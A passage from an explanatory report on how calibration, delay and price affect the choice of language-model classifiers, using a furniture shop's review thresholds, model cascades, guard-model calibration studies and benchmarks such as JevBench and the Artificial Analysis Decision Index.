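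The formula can even rank a useless classifier first. A program that labels reviews by flipping a coin has an F1 of about 0.5. If it answered instantly and cost $1 per million reviews, it would score 50, more than ten times the winning score of 4.66, which DistilBERT achieved.

Valdes Gonzalez presents the formula as a practical rule of thumb and prefers it to a weighted sum, which needs arbitrary weights. But dividing by cost is also a choice of weights, since it makes halving the cost as valuable as doubling F1. For BERT, halving the cost would save $13 per million reviews, whereas doubling F1 from 0.48 to 0.96 would prevent roughly 480,000 mistakes.

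Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, criticise a similar ratio called "cost of pass", which divides cost by accuracy. The ratio is justified on the grounds that a model with accuracy a needs 1/a attempts on average to get a right answer. They point out that repeating the same question doesn't reliably produce a right answer. A shop sorting messages also wouldn't know which attempt was right.

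### Expected cost in money

The third approach asks what each decision costs on average. If a label has probability r of being wrong, a mistake costs L and a review costs c, then accepting the label costs r × L on average. Review is therefore cheaper when

r > c / L

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model. Machine learning researchers call the same idea Chow's rule, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states as a theorem about when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow's papers on it date from 1957 and 1970.

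The furniture shop's threshold of 0.8 was based on a review costing $1 and a mistake costing $5. If the shop now estimates that a mistake costs $4, it should review a message when the chance of error is above 0.25, that is, when confidence is below 0.75.

| Confidence | Messages | Share wrong | Cost if accepted | Cost if reviewed | Model's confidence leads to | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
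| 0.95 | 600 | 10% | $240 | $600 | accept | accept |
| 0.80 | 300 | 30% | $360 | $300 | accept | review |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50% | $200 | $100 | review | review |

With the overconfident scores, the shop pays 240 + 360 + 100 = $700. If the scores were calibrated, it would send the middle group to review and pay $640. The model that gives every message 0.80 has no calibration error, but the shop would accept all its labels and pay $800.

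Overconfidence costs the shop money only when it changes a decision. For the messages at 0.80, the stated chance of error is 0.20 and the real one is 0.30, so the shop makes the wrong decision if a mistake costs between $3.33 and $5. At $7, it would review these messages either way, so the overconfidence would cost nothing. At $15, it would accept the 600 messages at 0.95 when it should review them, and lose an extra $300. *Every pooling rule has its world* notes that the true probability gives the lowest cost at every ratio of c to L. This is a good reason for a provider to aim for calibration, since its customers have different costs.

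*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) tested how confidence estimates affect the scores of AI agents that send commands to other software. In its high-risk setting, a correct command earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 9, and doing nothing scored 0, so an agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.9. Three small Llama models that relied on their raw token probabilities lost between 0.32 and 1.53 points per request, so they would have done better by never acting. Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples brought the average to about zero. Scoring above zero required better discrimination between correct and wrong commands, and only a method that also used signals from inside the model achieved this, gaining 0.01 to 0.02 points.

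### Imperfect and overworked reviewers

The calculation so far assumes that staff never make mistakes. If a reviewed label still has probability h of being wrong, then according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is cheaper only when the probability q that the model is right satisfies

q < 1 − h − c / L

If the shop's staff get 10% of reviewed messages wrong, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. A review then costs $1.40 on average, including the cost of staff mistakes, while accepting a message from the middle group costs $1.20. The overconfident model's scores now lead to the right choice, though only by luck.

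*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that sending cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. The relevant figure is therefore how often reviewers are right on the messages they receive. A staff member who sorts 98% of all messages correctly might do much worse on the ambiguous ones.

The same work proves that extra review capacity brings diminishing returns. For the shop, each of the first 100 reviews saves $1 on average, if staff make no mistakes. Each of the next 300 saves 20 cents, and each review after that loses 60 cents.

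The shop needs calibrated confidence to set a threshold from its costs, but not to fill a fixed number of review slots. If it has staff for exactly 400 reviews, it can send them the 400 messages with the lowest confidence. Correcting overconfident scores doesn't change which messages those are, as long as the correction keeps the scores in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that such a correction also leaves the trade-off between errors and the share of cases answered unchanged.

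A filter that blocks harmful comments needs two thresholds, because its two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose a missed violation costs $10, a wrongly blocked comment costs $4 and a review costs $1. If a comment has probability p of breaking the rules, publishing it costs 10p on average and blocking it costs 4(1 − p). Publishing is cheapest below p = 0.10, blocking is cheapest above 0.75, and review is cheapest in between. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that a rule of this form minimises cost when the scores are calibrated. If reviews are expensive enough, review is never the cheapest option.

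### Adding a price for delay

Zellinger (2026), in *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, extends the calculation to delay. It includes the work with Thomson and puts a price on everything that can go wrong with a request:

total cost = model's price + λ_L × delay + λ_E × (1 if wrong) + λ_A × (1 if unanswered)

Each λ is the amount the user would pay to avoid one second of delay, one error or one unanswered request. The best system is the one with the lowest average total.

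Suppose a review delays a message by an hour, and the shop values that delay at 10 cents. A review then costs $1.10, the error threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.275, and the shop should still review the middle group. The total cost is $680 with calibrated scores and $710 with overconfident ones. If the delay costs 30 cents instead, the threshold rises to 0.325, and accepting the middle group becomes cheaper than reviewing it.

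The same method gives a very different ranking of the IMDB models from the utility formula. GPT-4o costs $810 more per million reviews than RoBERTa but makes about 12,700 fewer mistakes, so it is the better choice of the two if a mistake costs more than 6.4 cents. Leaving delay aside, the cheapest model overall is:

| Cost of one mistake | Cheapest model overall |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 cents | DistilBERT |
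| 0.1 to 6.4 cents | RoBERTa |
| 6.4 to 9.8 cents | GPT-4o |
| above 9.8 cents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The utility formula always ranks DistilBERT first on this dataset, but that ranking makes sense only if a mistake costs less than a tenth of a cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 becomes less attractive when delay is also given a dollar cost. If a mistake costs $1, Claude's slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4o's is worth almost a second of extra delay only if waiting costs less than about $11 an hour.

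BERT is on the frontier but does not appear in the table, because no set of prices makes it the best choice. Randomly sending a third of the reviews to RoBERTa and the rest to DistilBERT would match BERT's accuracy at lower cost and with a shorter average delay.

The hardest number to find is usually the price of an error. In Zellinger's example for medical diagnosis, the average malpractice payout is about $500,000, and the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is about 1 in 1,500, based on rough figures for lawsuits and diagnostic errors. Multiplying the two gives $333 per error. This covers only the legal cost, so a hospital that also counted the harm to patients would use a much higher figure.

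Not every delay can be priced per second. A company with a fixed limit, like Airbnb's 200 milliseconds, should first exclude the models that exceed it and then compare the total cost of the rest.

Zellinger applied the method to six models on difficult mathematics questions. The three that wrote out long reasoning made mistakes on 3% to 6% of the hardest questions, compared with 22% to 31% for the others, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much. When delay was priced at zero, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 14 cents on the hardest questions, or 20 cents on easier ones. (The abstract gives 1 cent, which doesn't match these results.) When delay was priced at $5 per minute, they were generally the better choice once a mistake cost more than $10.

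Zellinger therefore recommends using the most powerful model available for work that a skilled person would otherwise do. The argument is weaker for routine classification, where mistakes may cost only cents and a small trained model can be as accurate as a large one. Zellinger excludes jobs such as processing millions of database records from this recommendation.

### How cascades save time and money

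In a cascade, the fast, cheap model sees every message and passes the doubtful ones on to a slower and more accurate model. If it passes on a share d of the messages, then

average cost = fast model's price + d × slow model's price

average delay = fast model's delay + d × slow model's delay

Suppose the fast model takes 0.1 seconds, the slow model takes 1.5 seconds, and the cascade passes 10% of messages to the slow model. The average delay is 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.25 seconds, a sixth of the slow model's. The cascade is faster on average than the slow model alone if it passes on less than 93% of messages.

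Tail latency behaves differently, because a message passed to the slow model takes the time of both models. If the slow model's answers always arrive after the fast model's, then at d = 10% the slowest 5% of requests are the slower half of the messages passed on. The p95 of the whole cascade is therefore the median delay of those messages, about 1.6 seconds. If the cascade passes on only 4%, the p95 is a fast-model delay of 0.1 seconds, and the slow answers appear only in the p99. A small change in the threshold can therefore make the p95 several times higher or lower.

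Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades on a real task at Khan Academy, an education website. The models read conversations between students and a chatbot and judged whether the student showed a particular piece of understanding. Three people labelled each of the 2,100 cases. The small model stated its confidence as a number, and Burleigh chose the cheapest confidence threshold that kept quality close to the large model's. Burleigh measured quality by kappa, which is agreement with the majority of the human raters, corrected for chance.

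| Models | Share passed on | Kappa: small, cascade, large | Cost saved | Median delay: cascade, large | p95: cascade, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | 76% | 2.1 s, 5.3 s | 8.2 s, 14.8 s |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | 49% | 1.2 s, 3.4 s | 10.5 s, 11.2 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 13% | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | 81% | 1.6 s, 9.1 s | 14.4 s, 36.2 s |

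The cascades' median delays understate the wait for students whose answers go to both models. The GPT cascade cut the median delay by 64% but the p95 by only 6%.

Cascades can also be slower than the formula predicts if the formula uses the slow model's average delay across all messages. This is because the messages passed on are harder than average, and models that reason before answering spend longer on hard problems. Zellinger calls this "latency drag". In one test, Llama 3.1 405B, which took 12 seconds on average, answered half of a set of mathematics questions and passed the other half to DeepSeek R1, which normally took 90 seconds. The formula predicts that the cascade would take 36% less time than R1 alone, but it took only 26% less. That implies R1 spent about 108 seconds on each question it received.

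Burleigh's Claude cascade shows signs of the same problem. If Opus had taken its usual time, the median case passed to it would have taken about 7.3 seconds, and the cascade's p95 should have been below that, but it was 8.2 seconds. A slow model that returns a single token without reasoning shouldn't have this problem, because its work depends on the length of the message, not its difficulty.

### How overconfidence breaks a cascade

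Suppose the furniture shop replaces its human reviewers with a larger model that costs 1 cent per message and labels 78% of the doubtful messages correctly. Each mistake costs $4, so the shop should send the larger model any message that the small model has less than about a 78% chance of labeling correctly. The 300 messages with a stated confidence of 0.80 actually have a 70% chance, so they should go to the larger model, but they stay with the small one because 0.80 is above the cutoff.

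| | Overconfident scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Messages passed on | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong labels | 172 | 148 |
| Price of the larger model | $1 | $4 |
| Average delay | 0.25 s | 0.70 s |

The overconfident cascade does better on speed and price, the two measures a shop can monitor without labelled data. But it makes 24 more mistakes, which cost $96, and saves only $3 in model fees.

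This shop could fix the problem by raising its threshold to 0.85, because the small model still gives higher confidence to the labels that are more likely to be right. A cascade fails more seriously when the model gives right and wrong answers almost the same confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reported a confidence of 1.0 while getting nearly half its answers wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that token probabilities were almost equally concentrated for correct and incorrect answers. Zellinger found that GPT-4o mini got 75% of the questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but returned a confidence of exactly 1 on 46% of all the questions. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones within that 46%, because they all have the same confidence.

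Burleigh's Gemini cascade had the same weakness. The small Gemini model gave only three different confidence values, and its average confidence was 0.98 even on cases where the human raters disagreed. The cascade's best threshold was 0.99, and it was the only one of the three cascades that did measurably worse than its large model.

The GPT cascade's high share of 47% is probably due to GPT-5.4-nano's weaker discrimination (an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.86 for Claude Haiku) and the larger quality gap between the small and large models. GPT-5.4-nano was 0.093 behind its large model in kappa, while Claude Haiku was only 0.036 behind. Burleigh blames underconfidence in the small model, but that can't be the main reason, because Burleigh tried every threshold, and a lower one would have compensated for scores that were too low across the board.

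Calibration matters more if a cascade compares the confidence of two models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) combined Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and kept the small model's answers where its confidence most exceeded the large model's. Correcting the confidence scores first improved results on all five datasets. If both models are overconfident to different degrees, the difference between their scores is misleading even when each model ranks its own answers well.

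### When one large model is better

A cascade is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the cost of the mistakes it adds. Zellinger expresses its error rate as

e = (1 − d) × e_fast + d × e_slow + Cov(D, slow wrong) − Cov(D, fast wrong)

where e_fast and e_slow are the two models' error rates over all messages, and D is 1 for a message passed on and 0 otherwise. The first two terms give the error rate if the cascade chose messages at random. The last term measures how well the fast model picks out its own mistakes. If the shop passed on 100 messages at random, they would include about 20 of the small model's mistakes. The 100 least confident messages include 50. The extra 30 mistakes per 1,000 messages are a covariance of 0.03. For the model that always reports 0.80, the covariance is zero.

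Zellinger tested three cascades on the hardest mathematics questions, all with Qwen3 235B as the large model. When delay was free, Qwen3 alone was generally better than the cascades once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. That threshold rose to $10 when delay was priced at 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 at $10 a minute. A cascade is therefore most useful when delay costs a lot relative to mistakes.

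The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios, including some where a mistake cost $10,000. On its own, Llama 3.1 405B was the least accurate of the six models, with an error rate of 31%. Zellinger attributes the cascade's success to P(True), which identified this model's mistakes better than those of the other two small models. If that is right, a buyer choosing the first model in a cascade should consider its discrimination as well as its accuracy.

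The evidence for this exception is thin. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made its judgement of its own work look better than it was, although it had the correct solutions when grading. The test had only 250 questions, on which Qwen3 alone would make about seven mistakes. At $10,000 per mistake, a difference of one or two questions would decide which system wins.

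## The benchmarks that exist

The furniture shop could skip much of its own testing if someone had already published each model's calibration error, delay and price on a similar task. Accuracy figures and some speed figures are easy to find, but calibration figures are much rarer. The two most useful benchmarks that report all of these measures together date from autumn 2026.

### What developers publish

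Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none on calibration. The only exception they name is OpenAI's earlier technical report on GPT-4, which documented how RLHF affected the model's calibration. Later releases omitted such results.

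The review is meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those in the review. The review covers only what developers publish about their own models, so it doesn't rule out calibration tests by outsiders.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the gap would be easy to close, because measuring calibration requires only a confidence value for each answer and a grade of right or wrong. Tests of multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and programming already provide the grades. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every leaderboard to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method.

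Confidence values can be hard to get. OpenAI and Google have restricted access to token probabilities, so an outside tester often has to ask the model to state its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that these stated values depend on the wording of the prompt and that benchmarks have no standard way to ask for them. Two leaderboards could therefore publish different calibration errors for the same model without either making a mistake.

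Open-weight models avoid this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench* covers 25 models on 49,931 six-option questions, and the released data include the score each model gave to every option. Anyone can compute ECE, the Brier score or AUROC from these 1.2 million answers. The lab's own display shows only whether the highest-scoring option was right.

### Hard questions and guessing

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, is probably the best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration error. It has 2,500 questions written by experts in many fields. The model answers each question and states a confidence between 0% and 100%. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The shop's model would have an error of √0.0055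 ≈ 0.074, compared with an ECE of 0.07.

The first models tested answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, and nearly all had calibration errors above 80%. These errors reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the models' confidence. A model that always gives 90% confidence has an error of 80 points if it gets 10% of the answers right, 40 points if it gets 50% right, and 2 points on a routing task where it gets 88% right. A falling calibration error on this exam therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence has become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, now lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

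OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, tested confidence in two ways on short factual questions with a single right answer. In the first test, models gave their confidence as a percentage, which was higher than their accuracy. In the second, researchers asked each question 100 times and compared how often the model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. More frequent answers were more often right, and for o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy.

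These tests measure verbalised confidence and agreement among samples, so they don't show whether a model's label probabilities are calibrated. SimpleQA's headline results include neither measure, only the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly; the model declined most of the others. In autumn 2026 the firm reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate shows how often a model guesses, but it doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't use the model's confidence in its answers.

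Suppose two models each answer 400 out of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers every question, stating 70% confidence on half of them and 10% on the other half, and is right 70% and 10% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. The second declines 500 questions and states 99% confidence on the other 500, of which it gets 100 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 17% (100 wrong answers out of the 600 questions it didn't answer correctly), but its confidence is 19 points too high. A chatbot's users might prefer the second model, but the furniture shop would prefer the first because it could send the answers with 10% confidence to a person.

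### Safety classifiers

Guard models are classifiers that check whether a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, is safe. They usually generate "safe" or "unsafe" as a token, so a tester can read and rescale the label probability as in the shop's example. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to systematically test the calibration of many guard models. It measures the ECE of nine open models on 12 datasets. It leaves out commercial moderation services because their scores aren't necessarily probabilities.

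WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for answers, at 11.4%. Results varied widely between datasets, and WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another. The error also depended on which chatbot had written the answers. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. Several of the guard models gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident.

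One of their results doesn't fit that conclusion. On requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. With that F1, at most about 13% of its labels were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong labels, so if both figures are right, most of the calibration error must come from underconfidence.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried a different way of getting the probability. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and estimates how likely the hidden words would be if the text were safe, and how likely they would be if it were unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods, s, gives the probability of "unsafe":

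P(unsafe) = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s))

This assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Because the score depends on all the words, a single alarming phrase should have less influence on it than on a model that predicts only the label.

They compared 13 guard models on seven datasets that LLaDA-Guard had not trained on:

| Model | Average F1 | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Average log loss |
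|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

The F1 averages leave out one dataset that contains only harmless requests. LLaDA-Guard has the best average on every measure in the table. Its lead on ECE is much smaller over Llama Guard 3 than over Qwen3Guard, the comparison Lek and colleagues emphasise. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, although Lek and colleagues describe its calibration advantage as stable across them. Its lower Brier score and log loss are better evidence that its probabilities are more useful. Llama Guard 4's log loss is far higher than the others', which suggests it made some mistakes with extreme confidence.

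The study also measures the "overconfident error rate", the share of all examples that a model labels wrongly with confidence above 0.9. A system that sends only labels below that threshold to review would miss these mistakes. The shop's model has a rate of 6%, because 60 of its 1,000 labels were wrong at a confidence of 0.95. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate and a low ECE, while Qwen3Guard was substantially worse on both.

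The rate is easy to understand but doesn't measure calibration. If the shop's 600 labels at 0.95 were right exactly 95% of the time, the rate would still be 3%. The model that gives every message 0.80 would have a rate of zero. The rate therefore needs to appear alongside the share of labels with confidence above 90%.

LLaDA-Guard's better calibration requires extra computation. By default, it scores three masked versions of each text for each of the two labels, six in all. Lek and colleagues found that using several masked versions instead of one reduced ECE.

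Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard appear in both studies, and so do several of the datasets. The ECE figures are nevertheless very different:

| Model | Dataset | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
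| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard | BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% |

The later study's ECE is lower in every row, often by about half, possibly because the studies differ in prompts, bins or data preparation. These gaps are much larger than LLaDA-Guard's lead of less than one percentage point over Llama Guard 3, so combining ECE figures from different studies into a single ranking would be a mistake. A ranking within one study can still be informative.

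### Speed benchmarks

MLPerf Inference compares processors and the software that serves models on them. Companies run the same models on their own systems and have to keep accuracy close to a reference value. In the server test, requests arrive at random times, and the result is the highest request rate at which the system meets its latency limits. In the offline test, all inputs are available at the start, and the result is throughput.

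MLPerf is useful for choosing hardware, but less useful for choosing a model. Its speed results don't include the network delay to a provider or the price of a label, and most of its tests of large language models involve generating much more than one token. It also doesn't measure calibration. This omission could matter even to a hardware buyer, because storing a model's weights at lower precision can change its probabilities while leaving most of its labels the same, and an accuracy check wouldn't detect the change.

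*AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis' main comparison of models and providers, highlights intelligence, output tokens per second and cost per task. Output speed has almost no effect on how long a model takes to return a one-token label, since nearly all of the delay comes before the first token.

### JevBench

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) presents JevBench, which scores intelligence, calibration, speed and cost together. Benchmark Heaven, a website that compares models and their prices, built and ran the test. On September 20, 2026, five days after Jev's launch, it used version 1.2 to measure 21 systems, including Jev, open imitations of it and several chat models. Each system made 534 decisions: 72 easy, 96 standard, 220 hard and 146 that involved judging an answer.

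Intelligence is a weighted average of accuracy on the four groups. Jev got 100% of the easy decisions right, 99.0% of the standard ones, 94.5% of the judging ones and 74.1% of the hard ones:

0.14 × 100 + 0.28 × 99.0 + 0.28 × 94.5 + 0.30 × 74.1 = 90.4

Jev also scored 82.7 for calibration, 83.3 for speed and 52.0 for cost. The JevBench Score is the geometric mean of the four numbers, which is the fourth root of their product:

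(90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^(1/4) = 75.4

The ordinary average would be 77.1. A geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and this determines how the two best chat models rank. The last column below shows the score recalculated without cost.

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Price per 1,000 decisions | JevBench Score | Score without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | $0.040 | 75.4 | 85 |
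| SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | about $0.022 | 74.7 | 81 |
| djev | 88 | 65 | 91 | 58 | $0.026 | 74.3 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | $0.242 | 66.2 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | $0.594 | 57.8 | 88 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were more accurate than Jev and scored higher on calibration, but they ranked 11th and 15th because of their prices. If the ranking ignored cost, they would take the first two places. Benchmark Heaven lets readers choose other weights, but all four of its preset alternatives include cost and omit calibration.

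Judging by the published figures, the cost score falls by about 30 points each time the price rises tenfold, regardless of how much the results improve. DeepSeek costs 55 cents more than Jev per 1,000 decisions. If a mistake costs the furniture shop $4, DeepSeek is worth the extra price as long as it prevents at least one more mistake in about every 7,200 messages. That seems likely if its lead in accuracy carries over to the shop's messages. Jev is the better choice for a user whose mistakes each cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

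The two chat models' calibration scores are surprisingly good, since chat models tend to be poorly calibrated. This may be partly because they were right so often. A model that is right 96% of the time and always reports 0.95 has an ECE of only 0.01. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, nearly all the answers were wrong. Calibration scores from easy or very hard tests are poor guides to how a model will do on ambiguous messages.

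The order at the top of the ranking is uncertain. Jev leads SemIf by 0.7 points and would lose that lead if its calibration score were three points lower. With only 534 decisions, chance could easily cause a change of that size. SemIf's price is an estimate. Benchmark Heaven also doubled the measured latency of systems that it ran itself or reached through a demonstration service, a stated assumption meant to imitate a busy server. SemIf would tie with Jev if its speed score were 87 instead of 84.

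Benchmark Heaven sent one request at a time, so its results don't show how latency rises with traffic. It measured a median latency of 0.65 seconds for Jev from a server in Germany. Jevals' *What Is Jev?* (2026), an explanatory website, gives 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for the same version. Artificial Analysis later measured 0.092 seconds for the next version. Part of the difference may come from the length of the inputs and the distance to TypeSafe's servers.

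The service classifier.dev scored 84.8, well above every system in the ranking. Benchmark Heaven left it out of the ranking because the service's fast tier runs Jev. Most of its advantage comes from a cost score of 84, which assumes that a customer on the $20-a-month plan uses all 200,000 classifications allowed each day, at a third of a cent per 1,000. A customer classifying 1,000 messages a day would pay 67 cents per 1,000 on the same plan, more than DeepSeek costs.

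JevBench also found that a small model's answers can depend heavily on the order of the options. One imitation of Jev got 72% of the yes/no judging questions right, but only 21% when Benchmark Heaven reversed the order of the two options. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compares eight decision models, including on their sensitivity to the prompt.

Benchmark Heaven publishes its tasks, code and scoring rules, so others can check the results, but developers can also train on the tasks or tune their systems to them. The ranking also changes quickly. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (Park, 2026), a Korean overview of open decision models, reports that by October 5 Cygnet led with 73.7, followed by Winnow-12B Q8 with 73.2 and Jev with 72.1. New competitors can't be the only reason for the change, because Jev's own score had fallen by 3.3 points in two weeks. The test, the price or the measured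 performance must have changed too.

Park also describes the Jev Decision Index, a community project that scores 70 models on 38 benchmarks without counting speed or cost. Jev still ranked first, with 57.91 to Surogate Rune's 57.44. Both leaderboards use only English data, and only two of the 70 models list Korean as a supported language. A shop that receives messages in other languages can't assume that the same ranking applies.

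### The Artificial Analysis Decision Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 2 of its own Decision Index on November 8. It is separate from the community project, despite the similar name. It reports cost and time next to the main score instead of combining all of them into one number. For each question, if p is the model's probability for its chosen answer and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

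Decision Score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

The average score over many questions equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). An answer given with full confidence scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that gives its chosen answers a probability close to zero scores about 50 whether they are right or wrong, so the useful part of the scale starts at 50.

The formula comes from the shop's threshold rule. Suppose software accepts an answer only if p is above a threshold t. Accepting a right answer gains 1 − t, and accepting a wrong one loses t. The Decision Score is the result averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, then rescaled. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

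For the shop's model, the score is 50 × (1 + 0.80 − 0.1475) = 82.6. The model that always reports 0.80 gets 82.0. Removing all the overconfidence from the shop's model would raise its score only to 82.9, whereas ten more correct labels would add about half a point even if the Brier score stayed the same. Overconfidence matters more in the shop's costs. At $1 per review and $4 per mistake, it cost the shop $60, while ten fewer mistakes would save at most $40. The results differ because the index gives equal weight to every threshold and the shop uses only one.

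Calibration can still change the ranking. The largest test in the index, AA-Paperclip, uses 1,500 private documents such as receipts and résumés. A model passes a document only if it answers all 15 questions about it correctly. A decision model called Clef passed 36% of the documents, and another, Celeris-1.1 Decision, passed 24%. But Celeris had the better Brier score, 0.15 compared with Clef's 0.27, so both get a Decision Score of 54.5.

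AA-Paperclip also shows how small amounts of overconfidence accumulate. The confidence for a document is the product of the 15 answer probabilities. Drex Max v1.1, from Nace AI, got 97% of its individual answers right and passed 63% of the documents, which matches 0.97^15 ≈ 0.63. If a model with the same accuracy gave each answer a probability of 0.99, its confidence for the whole document would be 0.86, or 23 points too high.

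Drex Max v1.1 narrowly led the decision models on the whole index. Two chat models scored higher, but they were far slower and more expensive:

| Model | Decision Index | Cost per million tasks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drex Max v1.1 | 73 | $102 | 0.275 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 76 | $1,530 | 11.34 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum reasoning | 77 | $6,240 | 32.65 s |

The list price per token can be misleading. GLiDE v1.2 also scored 73, and its list price is only 33% higher than Drex Max's. But users pay for the document again with each question, so an AA-Paperclip task uses about 63,000 input tokens instead of 9,000. GLiDE costs $780 per million tasks, nearly eight times as much as Drex Max.

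Only some of the six tests in the index resemble sorting messages. In version 2.1, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Paperclip a weight of 30%, a test of whether a model should call a software tool 10%, and the other four tests 15% each. Those four cover judgements about workplace documents, factual knowledge, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and consistency. The knowledge and exam questions include an "I don't know" option, and any probability the model gives that option lowers its confidence in the other answers.

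The consistency test, AA-Symmetry, has 120 questions, each in several equivalent forms, with the options reordered or a yes/no question negated. A model gets no points for a question if its top answer changes. Otherwise, it loses more points the more the probability of that answer varies. A model can score well without being useful by consistently answering "I don't know". Baseten's Mammoth 27B scored 96 out of 100, which Artificial Analysis attributes to how often it declines to answer.

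Private data make up 45% of the index, up from 25% in the first version. This makes the index harder for developers to train on than JevBench, but outsiders can't check the private questions and answers.

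## Why training on text tends to calibrate a model

Developers train base models only to predict the next token, yet these models often give their answers probabilities close to the rate at which those answers are right. The main reason is the loss that pretraining minimises, although a low loss doesn't guarantee calibration.

### Early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the options of multiple-choice questions with letters and read the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, and on four other sets of questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no clear link to accuracy,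 so easy questions don't explain the result.

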